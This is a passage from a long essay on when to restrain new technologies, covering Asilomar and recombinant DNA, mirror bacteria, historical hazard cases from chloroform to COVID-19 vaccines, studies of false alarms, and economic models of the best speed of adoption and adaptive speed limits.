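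Critics also argue that Asilomar succeeded only because the scientists chose a narrow question. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, says the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. At the meeting, an activist group called Science for the People circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, but the participants never formally discussed it. Cobb (2025) adds in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg learned a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on the key technique. Had the public known, the scientists' restraint might have looked like a way to protect their profits.

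The most serious omission was biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them just as it began a huge expansion of its programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Outsiders learned of the programme from scientists who had worked in its civilian branch, some of whom defected, according to a paper from the National Defense University. In June 1982 the NIH committee voted against adding a weapons ban to the guidelines because it thought the treaty already covered them.

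A full debate at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet bioweapons programme, since signing a treaty had not. The Asilomar agreement bound people who wanted to avoid accidents and had colleagues watching them. It included no way to detect a government secretly seeking dangerous germs.

### Conditions that made the pause possible

People who propose pauses in other fields, including those who want to slow AI development, often cite Asilomar, but it took place under unusual conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, so most of the leading researchers could fit in one conference hall. The NIH paid for the great majority of American projects and could withdraw its support. Scientists could also test the main fear cheaply, by checking whether bacteria survived in a gut or infected a mouse.

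Little money was at stake yet. Genentech was founded only in 1976. By June 1980, when the US Supreme Court confirmed that inventors could patent living organisms, companies had more to lose from a halt, but the NIH had already relaxed its rules twice.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says a meeting like the first would be hard to repeat because the tools are now cheap and widespread. He also thinks scientists should no longer make such decisions alone.

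The anniversary meeting partly bore him out. A wider range of people had a say than in 1975, but they agreed on much less. They discussed weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement, and reached no single conclusion. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Cobb, who was there, notes that the participants barely discussed altering human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

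### Mirror-image bacteria

The participants came closest to agreement on *mirror life*. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms.

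In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules, without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost undetected. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not attack it either. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell.

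A mirror bacterium might starve, because most natural sugars and proteins would be the wrong shape for it to digest. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form, and that someone could engineer the organism to use more kinds of food. Nobody can yet say which effect would be stronger.

Holding off disrupts less research now than it did in 1974. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, and research on mirror molecules for drugs can continue. But the restriction would be harder to relax in steps. Researchers in the 1970s could feed E. coli K-12 to mice because the strain already existed and they knew it well. Researchers today can test how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules, but they would have to build a whole mirror bacterium before they could test it.

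## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody depends on mirror bacteria yet, but most of the earlier technologies already had users when the first warning came, so stopping meant taking something away from people. The table compares sixteen cases. "Effective action" means the first step that greatly reduced the harm, and "cost of restraint" means what people lost, or would have lost, through waiting or restrictions.

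| Case | Benefit | First credible warning | Effective action | Latency | Reversibility | Who held the evidence | Harm done | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | Painless surgery | 1848 | By 1876 in London, not lasting everywhere | Minutes | High | Scattered doctors | About 1 death per 2,000 uses | Low, given ether |
| X-rays | Diagnosis without cutting | 1896 | About 1901 for burns, later for cancer | Weeks for burns, decades for cancer | High | Operators | Perhaps 13–24% of those who started in 1896 died of it | Low, since shielding was cheap |
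| Elixir sulfanilamide | A working drug in liquid form | Before sale, in journals | October 1937 | Weeks | High | Medical journals | 105 deaths | Almost none |
| Oxygen for premature babies | Survival | 1951 | 1954 | Months | High for the treatment, low for sight | Nobody until the 1953 trial | About 10,000 children blinded | High |
| DES | None | 1953 (no benefit) | 1971 | 15–22 years | Low for exposed daughters | Anyone who read the 1953 trial | Cancer in about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters | None |
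| Thalidomide | Sedative that was safer in overdose | 1960 (nerves), 1961 (births) | 1961–62 | About 8 months | Low for the children | Seller and a few doctors | At least 10,000 children | Low |
| Practolol | Heart drug that suited asthmatics | 1974 | 1975 | Under 5 years | High for the drug | Scattered doctors | Over 1,000 injured | High for beta-blockers as a class |
| Rofecoxib | Fewer ulcers | 2000 | 2004 | Unclear, hidden among ordinary heart attacks | High for the drug | Merck and the FDA | 88,000–140,000 heart cases (estimate) | Low |
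| Asbestos | Fire protection, insulation | 1898 | 1980s limits, 1999 ban (Britain) | 20–60 years | Very low | Firms and insurers, later independent doctors | About 2,500 mesothelioma deaths a year in Britain in the 2010s | Low for most uses |
| Leaded petrol | Efficient engines | 1922 | From 1973 (US) | Years | Moderate | Ethyl's laboratory | 2.6 IQ points per American (estimate) | Modest |
| CFCs | Safe refrigerators | 1974 | 1978 (US spray cans), 1987 treaty | Decades | Very low | Public scientists | Nearly 10% more skin cancer around 2060 | Low for spray cans, higher for refrigerators |
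| Nuclear power | Electricity with little air pollution | 1967 (core melting) | After 1979 | Hours for accidents, years for cancer | Low once fuel escapes | Manufacturers and the AEC | Perhaps 4,000–16,000 deaths from Chernobyl | High where coal replaced it |
| Polio vaccine | About 900 paralysed people spared in 1955 | 1954 (paralysed monkeys) | April–May 1955 | Weeks | High for the product | Cutter and a government laboratory | 158 paralysed, 11 dead | High |
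| Swine flu vaccine | Almost none | November 1976 | December 1976 | Weeks | High for the campaign | Doctors and the CDC | 32 deaths among vaccinated patients | Low in 1976, high in a pandemic |
| COVID-19 vaccines | At least 1.4 million deaths prevented | Early 2021 | April 2021 | Weeks | High, given other vaccines | National monitoring systems | 19 deaths from clots in Britain by March 2021 | Very high |
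| Recombinant DNA | Research, new drugs | 1971 | 1974 pause | Unknown | Feared to be nil | The scientists themselves | None known | Low for the pause, higher for later rules |

The gap between warning and effective action ranges from weeks to more than eighty years. The time the harm takes to appear explains part of this range. The Surgeon General acted on Cutter's vaccine two days after hearing of the first paralysed child, while asbestos workers fell ill decades after exposure. Chloroform killed within minutes, but London's hospitals took nearly thirty years to turn against it because no single doctor saw enough deaths to judge the death rate. Independent research led to quick limits on CFCs, even though the harm lay decades ahead.

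Whether a substitute was available best explains the last column. Ether could replace chloroform, mineral wool could replace much asbestos, and older painkillers could replace rofecoxib. Delay was harmful where people had no equally good substitute, as with the polio and COVID-19 vaccines, or where the substitute was worse, as when coal replaced German reactors.

### Five patterns and the cases that break them

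Many early warnings came from people who were not recognised experts in the field. Rollins, who warned about X-rays, was a dentist, Deane was a factory inspector, and Patterson was a geochemist. Other warnings came from insiders. Snow was a leading authority on anaesthetics, Bert Dunn was in charge of emergency cooling at the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor, and Bernice Eddy worked for the government. Most of them had some kind of expertise but no power over the decisions.

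Outsiders are also often wrong. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 with decades of hindsight. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen groups, and the amount of news coverage made no difference. An official who hears an alarm from an unlikely source should therefore look for an inexpensive way to check it before believing or dismissing it. Deane's warning about asbestos, for example, could have been checked by counting deaths.

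A second pattern is that people read a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* gives the example of BSE, or mad cow disease. British scientists identified it in 1986, but nobody began testing whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. Ministers meanwhile cited the lack of evidence for such transmission, though the tests eventually found some.

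A clean result gives more reassurance when the study was more likely to reveal the harm. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug is as likely as not to be dangerous. A clean study that had a 95% chance of exposing the danger should lower that estimate from 50% to about 5%. A clean study with a 33% chance, roughly the chance that the Chicago DES trial would have shown cancer in the daughters, should lower it only to 40%. Recombinant DNA differs from the other cases because the scientists who relaxed those rules also had direct evidence of safety.

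Sellers often controlled the testing. Ethyl paid for nearly all the research on leaded petrol for forty years, and Grünenthal called thalidomide completely safe without studying pregnant women. But doctors also misjudged chloroform and oxygen for years without a dominant company misleading them. Companies ran the main COVID-19 vaccine trials too, but those trials were randomised, the FDA set the minimum follow-up, and the finding that the vaccines worked has held up. Testing by sellers is less dangerous when someone else sets the conditions and can see all the results.

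Few people had the job of watching for slow harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) reports that over two decades the European Union spent about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on possible hazards. That share may be too small, but the percentage alone does not prove this, because hazard studies can cost less than product development. The ozone hole is a partial exception. British scientists in Antarctica had measured ozone for decades, although nobody had hired them to look for damage from CFCs.

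Finally, safety rules often protected the people who made a product and neglected those who used it. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules covered factories but not builders, and companies made leaded petrol plants safer but kept selling the fuel. Experts set X-ray limits for hospital workers years before anyone stopped shoe shops from irradiating children. Inspectors can visit a few factories more easily than many building sites. Drug law is an exception because a company must apply before it sells a drug, so regulators can protect every patient at a single point. The American ban on CFC spray cans worked in a similar way.

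### The European Environment Agency's twelve lessons

In 2001 the European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from its fourteen hazards. X-rays, asbestos, CFCs and DES were among them, so those four cannot test the lessons independently. The other cases in the table give a fairer test:

1. **Expect harms that nobody has imagined.** The monkey virus in early polio vaccine supports this. The Agency suggests treating persistence and wide spread as warnings in themselves, since a long-lasting chemical cannot be recalled.
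2. **Pay for long-term monitoring.** Leaded petrol is the clearest support, because nobody in government did the studies recommended in 1926.
3. **Search for blind spots in the science.** The Hyderabad commissions trusted dogs, which seldom died of chloroform as people did.
4. **Bring in other disciplines.** The Asilomar scientists later wished they had involved more experts on infection.
5. **Check how a product performs in practice.** Salk's method worked in carefully tested batches but failed in some of Cutter's large ones.
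6. **Examine claimed benefits as closely as risks.** The FDA found nearly a third of the older drug products it reviewed ineffective.
7. **Compare alternatives and keep several in use.** Britain could switch younger people to another COVID-19 vaccine, but America had no second swine flu vaccine.
8. **Use what workers and local people know.** The support comes mostly from asbestos, where workers noticed deaths but also pointed to healthy pensioners.
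9. **Take account of the public's values.** The Cambridge review board gives modest support.
10. **Keep regulators independent of interested parties.** The AEC had to promote nuclear power and police it, and it tried to hide a worrying test.
11. **Remove institutional barriers to learning.** Dunn's memo never reached the operators who needed it.
12. **Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for ever more analysis.** The evidence is mixed.

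Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide supports the twelfth lesson. New York's oxygen limit counts against it, because officials turned a reasonable concern into a fixed rule and babies probably died as a result. The lesson holds best when people can easily undo the action and keep checking its effects.

None of the twelve lessons is that regulators should count the people who would have gained from earlier access. The Agency admits that costs and benefits were the hardest question for its contributors, most of whom were technical experts on the hazards. Its sixth lesson is to scrutinize benefits, but the examples are mostly of exaggerated benefits, such as those of DES. A contributor who had studied the drug lag might have proposed a lesson about the people who lose out when access is delayed.

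### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The Agency's fourteen hazards included no false positives. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for some in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false positive. Hansen and Tickner presented the study in the Agency's second volume in 2013.

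Their definition requires that regulators suspected a risk and acted on it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Deciding only to do more research did not count as regulation. Later evidence must also have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

To apply this test, the researchers first looked for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. If expert panels disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. They sorted the 88 as follows:

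| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu is the best known of the four false positives. Besides the deaths, the campaign cost the US government over $100 million, and lawsuits and compensation probably cost about the same amount again.

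Saccharin is an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a warning label from 1977, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner note that nobody in 1977 could have known about this difference between rats and people.

Food irradiation uses radiation to kill germs and insects. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe, and the FDA began allowing new uses two years later. Hansen and Tickner think the delay did consumers little harm, since better hygiene could also prevent food poisoning. They assume that food companies improved their hygiene, but they acknowledge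 that poor practice was widespread.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, damaged American maize in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and had farmers plant more maize in 1971. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

In two of the four cases, the government took precautions without restricting anything. It vaccinated people against swine flu and increased maize planting to guard against blight. Precaution can therefore mean deploying something quickly, though the haste of the swine flu campaign harmed people.

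### Why four out of 88 is not an error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, which matters because the undecided group is the largest. Among the 64 cases classed as real, undecided or false, false positives would make up 6% if every undecided risk proved real and 56% if every one proved imaginary, although regulators may not have acted in all of these cases.

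Confirming a false positive also requires very strong evidence. Proving that something does *not* cause cancer is so difficult that, when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. Counting a risk as real seems to require less evidence. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to measure the principle's record but objects that the researchers counted some risks as real without evidence of harm. For dioxin, they relied partly on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Cox argues that even a nonexistent risk could be counted as real under such criteria.

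The sample is also a problem, because most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of regulation and writers on health scares. One source was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Some claims were very weak, such as that global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer were false alarms. The study therefore shows mainly that people who complain of over-regulation are often wrong. Measuring how often regulators are wrong would require a random sample of their decisions.

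Other samples give very different shares of false alarms. Of the 31 alarms on Mazur's list, 13 (42%) were false. An opinion writer in The Gazette, an American newspaper, describes choosing 26 past alarms as analogies to concern about global warming and finding all 26 false. Someone who picks alarms because they resemble a supposed false alarm will tend to find false alarms. The European Environment Agency leans the other way, having promoted precaution since 2001, although Hansen and Tickner published their full list so that others could check it.

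The definition of a false positive also leaves out some harmful restraint. Oxygen really did blind babies, so limiting it to 40% would not count as a false positive, even if the limit killed more babies than it saved from blindness. That limit and America's delay in approving beta-blockers may be the two deadliest examples of restraint in the medical cases, but neither is among the 88.

Alarms that never lead to regulation can also do harm. Merrell, which had tried to sell thalidomide in America, also made Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its successor withdrew Bendectin in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although large studies found no link. No agency had banned the drug, so Hansen and Tickner class it as an unregulated alarm. They put the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism in the same category, after which fewer British parents vaccinated their children.

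### The critics' case and the reply

Hansen and Tickner include the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among the critics of the precautionary principle. Wildavsky argued that people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. If nobody may try anything until its safety is certain, society loses discoveries that would have made it safer, including better substitutes for existing hazards. Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. It would forbid both running a nuclear reactor and replacing it with a coal plant. In his view, people think the principle tells them what to do only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

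According to the US National Academies, leaning towards caution protects people only if the money spent has no better use and removing a hazard does not create a significant new one.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that few governments use its strong version, and the European Environment Agency says regulators should weigh the consequences of both action and inaction. Philosophers also disagree about whether the principle is coherent as a decision rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it is not, and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) disputes his argument.

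Hansen and Tickner add that false positives may do less lasting damage, because regulators can notice and correct them quickly. This is doubtful, since the saccharin label lasted 23 years, the FDA took 15 years to resume approving food irradiation, and doctors took about a decade to relax the oxygen limit. Hansen and Tickner also think mistaken precaution can prompt useful research, as the saccharin warning encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. That is plausible, though the same money might have produced something more useful elsewhere.

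Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule based only on the harms of the new technology, and the oxygen limit is a good example of the danger of such a rule. The objection is weak if the rule also covers the harms of restraint. Wildavsky's advice works for products such as vaccines, whose acute side effects appear within weeks, but not for asbestos, whose harms take decades to appear.

### Technologies that people held back

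Restraint is easy to forget, whether it prevented a harm or gave up a benefit, because people don't see what never happened. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for cases in which someone had strong reasons to pursue a technology but gave it up or slowed it because of possible harm to others.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases. The first is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The second is nuclear power, where it estimates that restrictions lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The estimate of lives lost is consistent with the German study's 1,100.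 The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. AI Impacts estimates that earlier challenge trials for COVID-19 could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives.

The last figure is probably too high. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that challenge trials usually enrol fewer than 100 people and that one published in 2022 had 36, all young and healthy. By the rule of three, a trial of 100 people that finds no side effects can exclude only those more common than about 3 in 100. Companies would still have needed tens of thousands of volunteers and some months of follow-up to look for rarer ones. A challenge trial might have shown sooner that a vaccine worked, which could have helped governments decide what to buy. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations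 project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives a lower estimate of many thousands of lives, based on saving more than a month.

Korzekwa attributes part of the restraint to the same lopsided blame that makes drug regulators cautious. He also describes a trap in geoengineering, where opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, yet have stopped small experiments that could test its safety. But he questions how strong the temptation to proceed was in the three cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk.

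AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and choosing promising examples, so its list has a selection problem too. Its uninvestigated candidates include airships, genetically modified crops and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Few people regret that construction does without nuclear explosions, so a longer list might make restraint look wiser than the first three cases do. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that people also underestimate how often restraint has happened. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. People later tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

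A decision to hold back a technology is easiest to judge when another country chose differently. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide looks wise because thousands of West German women took the drug and many had babies with birth defects. British and Norwegian trials showed that beta-blockers saved lives, so America's delay in approving them looks harmful. No such comparison exists for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, because every laboratory observed it.

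## Models of the best speed of adoption

Economists can use models where there is no historical comparison, as with the 1974 pause. They make assumptions about the benefits, the risks and how people learn about harm, then work out which speed of adoption does best. A model can show which facts matter most, though not how dangerous a technology is. The historical cases help to show which assumptions are realistic.

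### How far exposure grows before the first harm

Suppose the number of people ever exposed to a technology doubles every *D* years, and harm appears *L* years after exposure. By the time the first users fall ill, exposure has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). If *L* is 30 and *D* is 10, the factor is 2³, or 8. If *L* is 1 and *D* is 0.25, it is 2⁴, or 16. As these illustrative numbers show, a short latency does not protect people when use grows fast enough, because the growth in exposure depends on how many doublings occur during the latency.

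Doctors also need many early users to notice a rare harm. If it strikes 1 user in 10,000, the rule of three implies that 30,000 people must have used the technology for the full latency before doctors have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. By then 240,000 people have been exposed in the slow example and 480,000 in the fast one, of whom about 24 and 48 will eventually be harmed. A delayed response also increases exposure more in the fast example. If officials take six months to act on the first case, exposure grows 8.3 times instead of 8 in the slow example, and 64 times instead of 16 in the fast one.

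The formula overstates the problem for a technology that has already reached most of its likely users, since its growth must slow. The formula also counts people exposed rather than people injured, and a sixteenfold rise in exposure to a good vaccine is mostly a benefit.

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, build a fuller model of the same problem. In their model, pushing some quantity to an untried level may trigger a catastrophe after a random delay, so past steps may already have set one in motion. They show how to measure this legacy from people's initial beliefs and the record of past levels. They also find that the best policy may be to stop expanding and resume later. Pausing can help because each quiet year makes it less likely that an earlier step did damage that has yet to appear. Britain had a legacy of this kind in the early 1970s, when its mesothelioma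 toll was still low.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 two papers, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution even from someone who does not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* is about wild land. An owner who leaves a forest standing can learn more about its worth and still fell it next year, but cannot undo felling it. Economists call the gain from being able to wait and learn the *quasi-option value*.

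For example, a product might bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but have a 20% chance of causing irreversible harm of 100.

- **Release to everyone now.** The benefit is 20 and the expected harm is 20% of 100, which is also 20, so the total is 0.
- **Wait one period for a test that reveals any harm.** Nobody benefits in the first period. In the second there is an 80% chance that the product proves safe and brings 10, so the total is 8.
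- **Release to 5% of people in a trial that reveals any harm.** The trial brings a benefit of 0.5 and an expected harm of 1. The 80% chance of a safe release to everyone in the second period adds 8, so the total is 7.5.

The quasi-option value here is 8, because waiting yields 8 while both releasing the product at once and banning it for good yield 0.

The ranking depends on the kind of harm and how people can find out about it. Suppose the harm is instead 15 a period and ends as soon as officials withdraw the product. Full release then has an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 5 before withdrawal, for an average gain of 15. If testing reveals nothing unless people use the product, waiting provides no information.

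| Harm | What can reveal it | Release to everyone | Wait one period | 5% trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, irreversible | A test without use | 0 | **8** | 7.5 |
| 100, irreversible | Only use | 0 | 0 | **7.5** |
| 15 a period, reversible | A test without use | **15** | 8 | 8.35 |
| 15 a period, reversible | Only use | **15** | 7 | 8.35 |

The 5% trial is the best choice in only one row but never the worst, which is a good reason to prefer it when officials do not know which row applies. If the harm is reversible, however, routinely choosing the trial gives up almost half the value of full release.

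The example assumes that the trial always detects the harm. If the trial can miss it, a clean result may lead officials to release a dangerous product to everyone. With an irreversible harm of 100, a trial followed by full release beats a permanent ban only if the trial has at least a 56% chance of detecting the harm. The Chicago trial of DES had about a 33% chance of detecting the cancer in daughters. If the harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, the trial is no better than waiting without learning anything. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the uncertainty.

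### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. A sector should switch once a year's gain from the new technology exceeds that year's expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster times the chance that the sector cannot switch back times the size of the resulting loss.

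Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back once it struck, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. They compare two new technologies, one that grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one and one that grows 1.8 points faster. The table applies their formula to these figures.

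| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, 0.6 points faster | Sectors that should have switched, 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

The best path starts slowly and then accelerates, reaching full adoption in about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. The faster-growing one deserves more caution for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage, so its potential harm grows faster too. Second, when output is growing quickly, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

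The second reason is that the model assumes a single household that lives forever, so delay only postpones its benefits. But heart patients who died in the 1970s before American regulators approved beta-blockers for them could not benefit later. The model therefore understates the harm of delaying a technology that saves lives.

The result also reverses when damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and warn readers to interpret its conclusions with caution.

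For hazards like asbestos, the weakest part of the model is how it treats years without a disaster. It assumes that a coming disaster is as likely to strike in the first year as in the twentieth, so even one quiet year is evidence of safety. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years on average to appear, and almost no cases appear in the first ten. With such a hazard, a quiet first decade should hardly lower the estimated chance that a disaster is still coming, and adoption should start even later than the table suggests.

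### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. In his two-period model, evidence of harm comes only from use, and the chance of finding the harm in the first period equals the share of people who have adopted the technology.

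Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a period and may also do harm of 30 a period, with no discounting. If people cannot learn whether it is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. Now suppose they can adopt it fully for one period and drop it in the second if it proves harmful. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value is 10 − 30*p* in the first period and 10 × (1 − *p*) in the second, or 20 − 40*p* in total, which is positive if *p* is below one in two. Even someone who puts the chance of harm at 40% should therefore adopt the technology fully, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it is harmful.

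If nobody can undo adoption, the chance to learn along the way means that optimists should start with fewer people and pessimists with more. Suppose two people assume the same benefit and harm but disagree about how likely the harm is. Someone who puts the chance at 30% would give the technology to everyone if no learning were possible, but should start with about 58% of people if it is. Someone who puts the chance at 36% would reject the technology if no learning were possible, but should start with about 44% if it is.

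*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where each adopter's experience emerges slowly. It also finds that people left to themselves adopt too slowly, because they ignore the value of their experience to others. A nursery that ran an oxygen trial in 1945, for example, would have done all the work, and every other nursery could have used the answer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Asbestos firms sold as much as they could because other people bore most of the harm. Both problems can occur with the same technology.

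According to Gans, the two models differ in how evidence of harm arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman assume what Gans calls "lab learning", in which evidence arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Gans assumes that it arrives only through use, so learning is a reason to adopt faster, especially if adoption is reversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, learning is never a reason to adopt faster, and it is a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible.

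Gans's model assumes that a 5% release has only a 5% chance of revealing the harm, which exaggerates how much use is needed. By the rule of three, 3,000 well-monitored users are very likely to reveal a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, whether the country has one million people or a hundred million. Beyond that number, wider use mainly helps to find rarer harms and those that appear only at scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short test but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. His practical advice is milder than his model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), he favours more small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

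### Which historical cases fit which assumption

Lab learning fits the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, where a few animal tests would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. It also fits the Cutter vaccine, because government scientists could have tested the batches before anyone received them. Recombinant DNA fits too, because researchers could feed the bacteria to mice. In these cases, the loss from waiting for the test was small compared with the possible harm. Thalidomide fits only partly, since the test result depended on the choice of animal.

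Learning through use fits the rare side effects of vaccines, such as the clots after AstraZeneca's, which only mass vaccination could reveal. Officials could not undo the doses already given, but they could stop giving more within days. The 1976 swine flu campaign also revealed its side effect through use, but no epidemic came, so the vaccinations had almost no benefit and the learning was not worth the harm.

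Oxygen for premature babies falls between the two. The harm could be discovered only by giving babies oxygen, but a trial with a few hundred of them was enough to show it, after ten years of general use had not settled the question. Gans's model assumes that users generate evidence automatically, but in practice someone has to set up the comparison.

Some models assume that people learn about a technology's hazards as time passes, and others that they learn as more people use it. Neither assumption fits leaded petrol. From 1926 to 1965 nearly every motorist used the fuel, yet the public learned little about its harm because the sellers controlled the research. Under either model, those decades would have counted as growing evidence of safety.

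Wide use of asbestos revealed its harm only decades after exposure, when nobody could undo the damage. Researchers could learn of the harm sooner by studying the workers with the heaviest past exposure than by waiting for new users to fall ill.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Regulators seldom know whether they will learn more about a technology from the passage of time or from its use, so *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may care too little about public harm or gain more than the public does from success.

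They find that the best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the technology's scale at each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may do what it likes below the cap without paying a tax, but may not exceed it. The rule is best in the sense that it guarantees the public the highest worst-case payoff, whatever the firm privately learns and however much it likes risk, though another rule might do better on average.

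The proof relies on the ceiling to stop a reckless firm from going faster than the regulator would choose. A firm that stays below the ceiling probably wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. A firm more willing to take risks than the public would hold back only when that is good for the public too, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to expand. A tax that rose with scale could discourage the firm from expanding even when expansion was safe.

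Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. Earlier, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they found that a hard quota on experiments, combined with a fixed tax, gave the best worst-case result when people learned only by doing. They compare that rule to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try something new within set limits.

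The adaptive speed limit is a formal version of staged deployment. Drug trial phases come close to it. The recombinant DNA guidelines followed the same principle but adapted slowly, and New York's 40% oxygen rule set a limit with no means of adapting it.

The result assumes that the regulator can see and control the scale of use. Merrell's loosely supervised "research" on thalidomide is an example of a limit that failed without such control. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their theory does not settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. A regulator who badly misjudges the danger can choose the ideal type of rule and still set the limit far too high or too low.

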